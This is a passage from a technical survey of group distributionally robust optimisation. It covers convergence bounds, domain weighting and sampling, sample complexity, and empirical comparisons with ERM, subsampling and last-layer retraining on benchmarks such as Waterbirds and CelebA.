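The algorithm can be read as a repeated game. A model player chooses $\theta$ to make the weighted loss $L(\theta,w) = \sum_d w_d L_d(\theta)$ low, and a weight player chooses $w$ to make it high. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, analyse the game through each player's regret, which is how much worse the player did over $T$ rounds than with the best single choice in hindsight:

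$$R_w = \max_w \sum_t L(\theta_t, w) - \sum_t L(\theta_t, w_t), \qquad R_\theta = \sum_t L(\theta_t, w_t) - \min_\theta \sum_t L(\theta, w_t).$$

Adding the two cancels the losses that the players actually incurred. Two more facts complete the argument. If the losses are convex, the average parameters $\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \theta_t$ have a loss on any mixture no higher than the average loss of the $\theta_t$. And the lowest loss achievable against the average weights can't exceed the lowest achievable worst-domain loss, because the worst domain is at least as hard as any mixture. Hence

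$$\max_d L_d(\bar\theta) - \min_\theta \max_d L_d(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{R_\theta + R_w}{T}.$$

The left side is the optimality gap, which is how far the averaged model's worst-domain loss is above the best possible one. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent and the exponential update both have regret that grows like $\sqrt T$, so the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

The guarantee applies to the average of the iterates, and the last iterate can be much worse. For example, with losses of $t$ on A and $1-t$ on B, the solution is $t = 0.5$. When $t$ is low, B has the higher loss and gains weight, so training raises $t$. But B's accumulated weight takes time to fall, so $t$ overshoots 0.5 before it turns back. The iterates circle around the solution, so a run that stops at an arbitrary step may end far from it, even though the average of the iterates approaches 0.5.

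### The convergence bound and its limits

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected gap after $T$ steps is at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\big)}{T}}.$$

$B_\Theta$ is the largest allowed length of the parameter vector, $B_\nabla$ limits the length of the gradient, and $B_\ell$ is the largest possible loss. The product $B_\Theta B_\nabla$ measures how hard the model player's task is, and would appear even with a single domain. The term with $\log m$ comes from the weight player and grows slowly, since going from 10 domains to 100 only doubles the logarithm.

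The factor $m$ in front has a larger effect. Each step uses data from only one domain, so to estimate the losses on all of them, the proof multiplies the drawn domain's loss by $m$ and counts the others as zero. With ten domains, a domain's loss of 0.5 is counted as 5 in one step out of ten, on average, and as 0 in the rest. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With four domains and all three constants equal to one, the bound is about $39/\sqrt T$, or 0.39 after 10,000 steps and 0.039 after a million. It shows that the algorithm converges, but it is too loose to use for deciding when to stop.

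This guarantee doesn't carry over to deep networks. Their losses are not convex, so averaging the parameters of two good networks may give a bad one. In their experiments, Sagawa and colleagues don't average but keep the model from the epoch with the best worst-domain accuracy on validation data. They also use momentum, which the proof leaves out. The bound also applies only to the distributions from which the algorithm draws, so if it draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the bound limits the worst-domain loss on that set, not on new data.

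Sagawa and colleagues found that the algorithm still behaved well in their networks. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, had less success with it on a simulated regression problem with three domains, where they could calculate the best worst-case function exactly. Over 100 runs, a neural network trained with the algorithm had a mean squared error of 11.9, compared with 7.0 for an ordinary random forest and 2.3 for a random forest built to minimise the worst-domain loss. The comparison changes both the model and the algorithm, so it can't show which one caused the network's higher error, but it does show that a network trained on the worst-case objective can end up further from the worst-case solution than a model trained without that objective.

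### Step size and the jump to the worst domain

An earlier group DRO algorithm picked the domain with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and they consider the gradual update important for both stability and the proof.

Noisy loss estimates are one reason to change the weights gradually. Suppose the true losses on two domains are 0.50 and 0.52, but a small batch gives estimates of 0.60 and 0.45. Putting all the weight on the domain with the higher estimate would favor the wrong one. The exponential update with a step size of 0.01 moves that domain's weight only from 0.5 to 0.5004. Over 1,000 steps, the errors largely cancel while the real difference of 0.02 adds up, so the harder domain ends with a weight of about 0.55.

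Jumping to full weight on the worst domain can fail even without noise. In the example with losses $\theta^2$ and $4(1-\theta)^2$, full weight on A leads to $\theta = 0$, where B has a loss of 4. Full weight on B then leads to $\theta = 1$, where A has a loss of 1. If the model adapts fully each time, it alternates between these two solutions and never gets near $\theta = 0.67$.

A large $\eta_w$ brings back some of this behaviour, because the weights then follow the errors of individual batches. The same difficulty arises in the post-training of language models. A very small $\eta_w$ keeps the weights close to their starting values throughout training, so the result hardly differs from equal weighting. In Soma and colleagues' theory, a good value for their first algorithm is $\sqrt{2\log m/(mT)}$ when losses lie between 0 and 1. For six domains and two million steps, this is about 0.0005.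 At that value, domains with losses of 0.2 and 1.0 would need roughly 9,000 steps to reach the 55-fold difference in weight that the worked example reached in ten. Soma and colleagues still tuned a multiplier on their step sizes in every experiment.

### Which domain to draw next

Equal sampling matters for the weights as well as for the model. Suppose the algorithm drew one example at a time in natural proportions, with 90% from a domain with a loss of 0.2 and 10% from a domain with a loss of 1.0. The exponents would grow at average rates proportional to 0.18 and 0.10, so the easier domain would gain weight merely because the algorithm drew it more often. Averaging the losses within each domain of a batch removes that bias, but batches drawn in natural proportions often contain no examples from rare domains. For instance, about 22% of Waterbirds batches of 128 images would contain no waterbird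 on land.

Once the weights become unequal, equal sampling still wastes many steps on domains whose gradients the algorithm scales down to almost nothing. Soma and colleagues draw each domain with a probability equal to its current weight and leave the gradient unscaled. To correct for the unequal draws, they divide the loss by that probability when they update the weight. This method improves the bound on the gap by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap that shrinks faster than $\sqrt{m/T}$.

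In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) draw one example from each of the $m$ domains at every step. Their method needs fewer steps, but each step uses $m$ examples.

| Method | Draws at each step | Examples needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | one example, all domains equally likely | $m^2 \log m/\varepsilon^2$ |
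| Soma and colleagues | one example, domains drawn by weight | $m \log m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | one example from each domain | $m \log m/\varepsilon^2$ |

With ten domains, the first method needs about ten times as many examples as the others. These are worst-case bounds, but Soma and colleagues saw the same ordering when they trained linear models. Both of their algorithms converged faster than the original on census records with six domains, and on synthetic data the difference grew as the number of domains increased from 10 to 100.

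Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, trained neural networks by drawing examples from domains in proportion to the domain weights, instead of scaling the losses by those weights as the original algorithm does. With standard training settings, this raised worst-domain accuracy from 76.9% to 86.4% on Waterbirds, from 41.7% to 88.9% on CelebA, and from 66.6% to 70.3% on MultiNLI. They suggest that scaling the losses makes the player that sets the weights too weak. But drawing by weight isn't a safe default. When they stopped training early on MultiNLI, accuracy was 43.1% with their method and 77.7% with the original.

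All of the bounds assume fresh examples, which run out quickly in small domains. The smallest domain in Waterbirds has 56 images, so drawing one new image per domain at each step would exhaust it after 56 steps. To use the rest of the data, Zhang and colleagues take more examples per step from the larger domains, which makes the gradients for those domains less noisy. For convex losses, the error on a domain with $n_d$ examples then shrinks like $1/n_{\min} + 1/\sqrt{n_d}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest domain. A large domain keeps nearly the rate it would have alone as long as $n_d$ is no larger than about $n_{\min}^2$. The largest domain in Waterbirds has 3,498 images, slightly more than $56^2 = 3{,}136$.

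### What the guarantee costs in data

How many examples does a worst-domain guarantee need if the learner may choose where each one comes from? Researchers study this question under the name of multi-distribution learning. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, define the aim as finding a model $h$, possibly a randomised one, with

$$\max_d L_d(h) \;\le\; \min_{h^*} \max_d L_d(h^*) + \varepsilon.$$

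This is the group DRO objective with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. The sample complexity is the smallest total number of examples that achieves it with high probability. It depends on the size of the model class, usually measured by its VC dimension $V$: the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 999 features and an intercept has $V = 1{,}000$. (Papers on the subject usually write $k$ for the number of domains and $d$ for the VC dimension.)

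Learning a single domain takes about $V/\varepsilon^2$ examples when the class may not contain a perfect classifier. Learning $m$ domains separately takes $m$ times as many. A learner that samples on demand, taking more examples from the domains where the model is doing badly, needs only about $(V+m)/\varepsilon^2$. If we ignore constants and logarithms and take $V = 1{,}000$, $m = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a single domain takes 400,000 examples and learning all 50 separately takes 20 million. Sampling on demand takes 420,000, which is 5% more than a single domain.

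Haghtalab and colleagues first proved an additive bound of this kind on the number of examples, for finite model classes, with the logarithm of the number of models in place of $V$. In their proof, the model player has to compare many models on one mixture of domains, and a single example from the mixture gives information about all of them. The weight player has to compare one model across all $m$ domains, which takes an example from each. But those $m$ examples don't depend on the current model or weights, so the algorithm can reuse them for the next $m$ steps and needs only two new examples per step on average. Zhang and colleagues object that this proof, like that of Soma and colleagues, mishandles the dependence between successive draws, and they prove bounds of the same order for convex group DRO with a different argument.

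The known bounds were worse for infinite classes. Awasthi and colleagues explained that researchers could avoid a term in $mV$ only by accepting one in $V/\varepsilon^4$. *Open Problem* asked whether both terms could be avoided at once. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) and *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that they could, reaching $(V+m)/\varepsilon^2$ up to small factors.

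This reduction in sample size depends on being able to collect more data. With a dataset gathered in advance, the number of samples needed returns to the order of $mV/\varepsilon^2$, as Awasthi and colleagues point out. Group DRO on Waterbirds or CelebA has this limitation. On Waterbirds, for example, the algorithm can draw the same 56 waterbirds on land more often, but it can't obtain new ones. A hospital network that is still recruiting patients could gain much more, and it wouldn't have to revise its plans after every patient. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that about $\sqrt m$ rounds of data collection, apart from logarithmic factors, are enough for a near-optimal total number of samples.

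Label noise changes the picture. If some classifier in the class makes no errors on any domain, on-demand sampling needs only about $(V+m)/\varepsilon$ examples. For a single domain the $1/\varepsilon$ rate survives bounded label noise, in which the best classifier is still in the class but each label is wrong with a probability below some limit under one half. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, asked whether it also survives for several domains. It does not. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, any method needs at least on the order of

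$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon} + m \cdot \min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\, \frac{V}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

examples. Learning the domains jointly thus costs about $m/\varepsilon^2$ on top of the cost of one domain, and the only way around that term is to learn each domain separately, at $V/\varepsilon$ apiece.

The extra examples are needed to check the model. A classifier fitted to an equal mixture of the domains, with a small average excess error, must be good on at least half of them, but it takes testing to find out which half. Without label noise, 300 consecutive examples without an error show with 95% confidence that a domain's error is below 1%. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even the best classifier appears to have a 25% error rate, and distinguishing 25% from 26% takes about 7,500 examples per domain. Learning one domain avoids this problem because it only requires comparing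 classifiers with each other on the same examples, so most of the noise affects them equally and cancels.

For the same $V$, $m$ and $\varepsilon$ as before, the approximate numbers of examples are:

| Labels | One domain | 50 domains, learned separately | 50 domains, sampled on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 400,000 | 20 million | 420,000 |
| Bounded noise | 20,000 | 1 million | 40,000 |
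| No noise, perfect classifier exists | 20,000 | 1 million | 21,000 |

Joint learning still needs far fewer examples than separate learning here, although the additional domains double the number needed for one domain. This advantage disappears when the model is simple and the tolerance is strict. With $V = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, separate learning takes about 50,000 examples, and joint learning can't use fewer.

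In this setting all the domains share the same best classifier, so the need for extra samples doesn't come from a conflict between them. The lower bound holds even though Hanashiro and colleagues let the learner return a different classifier for each domain. It rises further, by about $m\sqrt V/\varepsilon$, if the learner has to come within $\varepsilon$ of each domain's own lowest error without knowing that error.

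## Reweighting, overfitting and regularisation in large networks

Domain weights affect a model only through its training loss, which a large network can reduce almost to zero on every domain. If the loss is exactly zero on every domain, no other model can have a lower training loss on any of them, so the network minimises the ERM objective, every reweighted version of it and the group DRO objective at once. It may still do badly on new data. The expected loss on a domain is its training loss plus a generalisation gap, $L_d = \hat L_d + \delta_d$, so when the training losses are zero, the worst-domain loss is the largest gap. The training objective does not include that gap, whatever the weights.

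The influence of the weights fades well before the loss reaches zero. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example changes the score of its correct class in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. At $p = 0.999$ this is 0.001. A weight of 62, the ratio of the size of the most common domain in Waterbirds to that of the rarest, raises it to 0.062, about an eighth of the effect of an unweighted example at $p = 0.5$.

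Sagawa and colleagues observed the consequences in networks trained to convergence with standard settings. They used ResNet50, an image network, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a text network, for MultiNLI. On CelebA, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-domain test accuracy of 41.1%, while their average accuracies were 94.8% and 94.7%. On MultiNLI, worst-domain accuracy was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for group DRO. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%, although both fitted every training image. This difference is consistent with the zero-loss argument, which shows that the same set of models minimises all the objectives. A network with more parameters than examples can fit the data in many ways, and the weights might still influence which of these solutions training finds.

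### Why different weights can lead to the same model

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, argue that in the long run the weights do not influence even that. They consider all methods that weight each training example, with weights that may change from step to step, and take gradient steps on the weighted loss. These include ERM, importance weighting and group DRO.

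The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss, which predicts $\langle\theta, x\rangle$. The gradient on example $i$ is its input $x_i$ multiplied by the current error. A weight changes the length of this gradient but not its direction, so the total change in $\theta$ is a sum of multiples of the training inputs no matter how the weights vary.

Suppose there are two examples and three parameters, with $x_1 = (1,1,0)$, $y_1 = 1$, $x_2 = (0,1,1)$ and $y_2 = 0$, and training starts from $\theta = 0$. Training can only reach models of the form $a x_1 + b x_2$. Fitting both examples requires $2a + b = 1$ and $a + 2b = 0$, so $a = 2/3$ and $b = -1/3$, which gives $\theta = (2/3,\, 1/3,\, -1/3)$. The model $(1,0,0)$ also fits both examples and may well do better on new data, but gradient descent cannot reach it with any positive weights on the examples.

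Zhai and colleagues prove the general version for linearly independent inputs. If the training loss goes to zero, the final model depends on the starting point, the training inputs and their labels, but not on the example weights. The loss does go to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive value. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and found that ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

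The argument for neural networks uses a known approximation. As a network gets wider, its parameters move so little during training that it behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients at the start of training. The difference between the final predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network then shrinks to zero as the width grows.

Classification needs a different argument, because the logistic loss never quite reaches zero and the parameters grow without limit. Let $m$ be an example's margin, meaning how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

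$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)} .$$

A weight of 62 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\log 62$, or about 4.1. This matters when margins are around 5 but not when they are in the hundreds. In the limit, a linear classifier points in the direction that maximises the smallest margin for parameters of a given length, and that direction does not depend on the weights.

A different loss function could preserve the effect of the weights. Zhai and colleagues discuss a loss that falls like $1/m^\alpha$ for large margins $m$. With $\alpha = 2$, an example with weight 16 needs four times the margin of an example with weight 1 to have the same weighted loss, however large the margins become.

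Weak ordinary regularisation doesn't restore the effect of the weights. The most common form adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the parameter vector, or of its change since the start of training. For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if a penalised, reweighted model still ends with a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$. In the digit experiment, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the solutions differed.

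These results assume very long training and either linear models or extremely wide networks, so how well they apply to ordinary networks is an empirical question. The 17-point difference on Waterbirds departs from the prediction, as does the large gain on CelebA that Haghtalab and colleagues got with standard settings by drawing examples in proportion to the domain weights. The theory explains why reweighting often has little effect, but it doesn't show that reweighting must fail in a network of normal size trained for a normal time.

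### Strong penalties and early stopping

If weights matter only while the training loss is above zero, one remedy is to keep the loss from reaching zero. Sagawa and colleagues tried this by raising the penalty on the parameters from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA and, in separate runs, by stopping training after a small fixed number of passes through the data. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

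| Training | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst domain, ERM | Worst domain, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
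| | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularisation on its own made ERM worse on the rare domains of the two image datasets. A strongly regularised network can't fit every training example, and the domain weights determine which ones it misclassifies. ERM minimises average loss, which is lowest when the errors fall in the rare domains. With the strong penalty, the ERM network classified only 35.7% of training images correctly in the worst Waterbirds domain, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also reduced the generalisation gap in every domain, so group DRO's high training accuracy carried over to new images.

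How much average accuracy group DRO loses relative to ERM depends on whether ERM is stopped early. When both are stopped early, group DRO's average is 0.6 points lower on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. But someone who cared only about the average might not stop ERM early. Compared with ERM under standard training, early-stopped group DRO's average is 4.1, 3.0 and 1.1 points lower, respectively, while its worst-domain accuracy on CelebA is 47 points higher.

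The kind of regularisation also matters. On MultiNLI, only early stopping improved worst-domain accuracy. With a stronger penalty, accuracy on the worst domain was similar to or lower than with no penalty.

### Adjusting for the size of each domain

Even a strongly penalised network overfits small domains more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model trained by group DRO with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest domain, and by 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses therefore don't give equal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues add an estimate of the gap to each domain's training loss:

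$$\min_\theta \max_d \left\{ \hat L_d(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_d}} \right\}.$$

The square root follows the usual form of generalisation bounds, and the user tunes the constant $C$. The best value on Waterbirds was $C = 2$. The added term is then 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the smaller domain's training loss has to be about 0.23 below the larger one's for the two adjusted losses to be equal. In ERM the same term would only add a constant to the objective, which would not affect training.

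On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-domain accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between domains, it raised worst-domain accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, performance improved on the small domains but worsened on the large ones.

### Group DRO against equal-frequency sampling

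Learned weights are worth the extra effort only if they outperform simple fixed ones. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a model trained by sampling every domain equally often. They tuned the penalty for each method over the same grid and stopped each run at the epoch with the highest worst-domain validation accuracy.

| Dataset | Average: ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO | Worst domain: ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
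|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling achieves most of the gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI it falls below ERM by both measures. The worst-domain difference of 1.6 points is no larger than one standard deviation of either figure, so equal sampling may make no real difference there. It trails group DRO by 13 points, which is far too much to be noise. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasises the rare domain at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this by lowering a domain's weight once its loss is no longer high.

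### Effective sample size

Upweighting a small domain also makes the fitted model depend on fewer examples. Suppose that each example carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and that the weights $w_i$ of the examples sum to one. A weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, whereas an ordinary average of $n$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

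$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Take 1,000 examples, 950 from one domain and 50 from another, and weight the domains equally. Each example in the large domain has weight $0.5/950$ and each in the small one $0.5/50$, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.25/950 + 0.25/50} \approx 190 .$$

The weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of 190 examples. The same factor appears in the variance term that Holstege and colleagues derive for weighted linear regression. The small domain accounts for nearly all of the loss of precision. Increasing the large domain from 950 to 9,500 examples would raise the effective size only to 199, and no number of large-domain examples could raise it above 200, four times the size of the small domain. Adding 50 small-domain examples to the original 1,000 would raise it to about 360. Reducing the small domain's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 would also help,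 making the original 1,000 examples count as about 680.

By the same formula, equal weights on the four Waterbirds domains reduce the effective sample size from 4,795 images to about 650, and equal weights on the CelebA domains reduce it from 162,770 to about 20,000. The formula is for weighted averages, not neural networks, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that equal weighting is riskier on Waterbirds than on CelebA.

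Holstege and colleagues choose weights that balance this variance against the bias of training on the wrong mixture. They have no formula for the best weights on real data, so they search for them. They hold out part of the training data, fit the model on the rest with the current domain weights, calculate how the held-out loss would change with each weight, adjust the weights and repeat. When the aim is worst-domain performance, they use the worst-domain loss only to adjust the few domain weights, and they measure it on the held-out examples. Ordinary group DRO fits all the model's parameters to the worst-domain training loss, which makes overfitting easier.

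They applied the search to five existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, refitting only the last layer of each network. The measure the weights were meant to improve rose significantly in 12 of the 15 cases, at a lenient 10% level. Only five gains exceeded one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points. Waterbirds benefited most, as the theory predicts. When they shrank CelebA, the benefit of optimised weights peaked at about a tenth of the original data and fell at smaller sizes, probably because the held-out part became too small to choose weights reliably. The search requires repeated refitting and second derivatives of the loss, which would take a lot of computation for a whole network.

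### Balancing the data

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether group DRO does better than simply balancing the domains by equal-frequency sampling or subsampling. Besides the three datasets already described, they used CivilComments, where the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic and the attribute is whether it mentions an identity such as a religion or gender. For each method they tried 50 random combinations of settings, including learning rate, penalty and batch size, and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-domain accuracy on validation data.

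The last column of the table shows how far the average over the four datasets fell when only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping were considered.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Drop with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 9.4 |
| Equal-frequency sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 12.0 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 1.5 |
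| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 10.3 |

Group DRO has no clear lead except on MultiNLI. ERM does far better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in those of Sagawa and colleagues, who reported 47.8% on CelebA and 63.7% on Waterbirds. Group DRO's advantage over ERM falls from 41 points to 7 on CelebA and from 28 to 2 on Waterbirds, probably because of the wider search over settings. On MultiNLI it is 10 or 11 points in both studies. Much of the gain attributed to robust objectives on the image datasets may therefore come from tuning. This tuning needs domain labels, and when Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average validation accuracy, which can be computed without them, the four methods lost 10 to 17 points.

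Subsampling needs little regularisation because, in the linear theory, discarding examples changes which solutions fit. In the two-example model above, dropping $x_2$ moves the solution from $(2/3, 1/3, -1/3)$ to $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. Positive weights keep every example, so a network that fits them all can end at the same solution as ERM. For classifiers, subsampling can remove the examples nearest the boundary, which determine the maximum-margin solution. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling lowers worst-domain error for maximum-margin linear classifiers when the data have heavy tails, in which case a large domain contains more extreme examples than a small one.

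Subsampling is also fast, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. But it discards a lot of information, which may explain its results on MultiNLI. Only 7% of the training pairs there have a negation word in the second sentence, so the shortcut is of limited use and the network has to learn much more to do well. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that losing data to balancing hurts performance more than removing such a mild shortcut helps.

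Early-stopped equal sampling has a similar drawback. The paper's best run with it on MultiNLI lasted two epochs. In that time the network would have trained on each entailment pair with negation about 45 times, but on only about 64% of those without negation.

### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods change how the whole network is trained, but the features that ERM learns may already be good enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested ERM networks on Waterbirds images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-domain accuracy of 73.8% on normal images and 93.7% on grey ones. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 38.4% on normal images and 94% on grey ones. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds,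 but their last layers gave the backgrounds too much weight.

The remedy is to replace the trained network's last layer with a new one fitted on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from each domain. Kirichenko and colleagues took this set from the validation data, fitted the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the results. The table shows worst-domain accuracy followed by average accuracy, with the average weighted by each domain's share of the training data.

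| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

Last-layer retraining roughly matches group DRO on three datasets and falls three points short on MultiNLI. It needs domain labels only for the validation data, and fitting the new layer takes minutes. It also avoids the zero-loss problem, because the network has not fitted the held-out examples. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data for the last layer works considerably less well. The comparison somewhat favours last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, whose standard validation set is more balanced than its training set, as Holstege and colleagues point out. Last-layer retraining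 fits the new layer to those extra examples of rare combinations, while group DRO uses them only for tuning.

The method can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit using images of a simple handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Retraining the last layer could not recover the car-or-truck distinction well when the digit predicted the class perfectly in training, but it could when the digit was wrong in 1% of cases. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded more cautiously that it can raise worst-domain accuracy, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to the shortcut.

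### What happens with very little data

Benchmarks such as CelebA have over a thousand examples in their smallest domain, but a hospital may have fewer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods on much smaller datasets. Most had 800 training images, with 8 in each rare domain, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each rare domain. The tasks included recognising a smile, detecting cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals, and judging the maturity of ovarian follicles.

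They first trained a network by ERM without pretraining, then applied each method to the trained network. Three of the methods come from research on explaining a network's predictions. Projection removes the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut. A sensitivity penalty trains the network to respond less to that direction. Counterfactual augmentation generates altered images that change the network's prediction, and a teacher then provides the correct labels. The images in which only the shortcut changed are added to the training data.

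Averaging their results over the nine versions of the datasets, with true domain labels for the methods that need them, gives the following accuracies.

| Method | Accuracy with domains weighted equally | Worst-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| Projection | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 78.9 | 60.5 |
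| Counterfactual augmentation | 84.1 | 63.4 |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining helped much less than in the benchmark papers. Delzer and Bender attribute this partly to how little training loss was left for either method to reduce, since the uncorrected network usually classified all its training images correctly, including the eight in each rare domain. The follicle dataset supports their explanation. Its smallest domain had 93 training images, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of the balanced retraining set correctly. Last-layer retraining raised worst-domain accuracy on this dataset from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method.

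The study's design put both last-layer retraining and group DRO at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images that the network had already fitted, to avoid giving the method extra data, and they continued from the existing layer instead of starting a new one. They also applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it for the main training. Counterfactual augmentation, by contrast, benefited from a teacher network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. The ranking therefore applies to repairing a trained network when data are scarce, and doesn't establish which method is best for training one from the start.

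Having only two validation images per rare domain also made tuning unreliable, because a model's measured accuracy on such a domain could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time has a one-in-four chance of scoring 100%, and a search over dozens of settings will probably produce several that do. A model that is right 80% of the time has a 36% chance of getting at least one of the two images wrong. Delzer and Bender found that validation results consistently overestimated test performance and sometimes pointed to the wrong settings. Any method that relies on tuning its regularisation has this weakness, including group DRO.

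### Training on each example once

The zero-loss argument depends on the model seeing examples repeatedly. If a model sees each example only once, as large language models do with much of their pretraining text, the loss on each example is computed before the model can memorise it. The training loss on a domain then estimates the loss on new data from that domain, so a high value indicates a real weakness, and the domain weights still affect the trained model without a strong penalty or early stopping. The loss in next-word prediction also stays above zero because text is partly unpredictable.

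The model then has to divide a limited number of parameters and training steps among the domains, and a high loss may reflect noise. Upweighting through larger loss factors still makes the model depend on fewer examples, even if it never trains on the same example twice.

Upweighting a domain by sampling can reintroduce repeated passes over its data. If a run processes $T$ tokens and domain $d$ has $n_d$ tokens and weight $w_d$, the model goes through that domain $w_d T/n_d$ times. In the four-language mixture described earlier, Swahili has 1 billion tokens and gets about 5% of the samples at a temperature of 3.33. A run of 500 billion tokens would go through the Swahili text about 25 times and the English text less than once. The Swahili training loss could then fall well below the loss on new Swahili text, as happened with the Romanian data in Li and colleagues' translation experiments.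 An algorithm that sets weights by training loss would reduce Swahili's weight, even if the model had only memorised the text.

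## Noisy domains and excess loss

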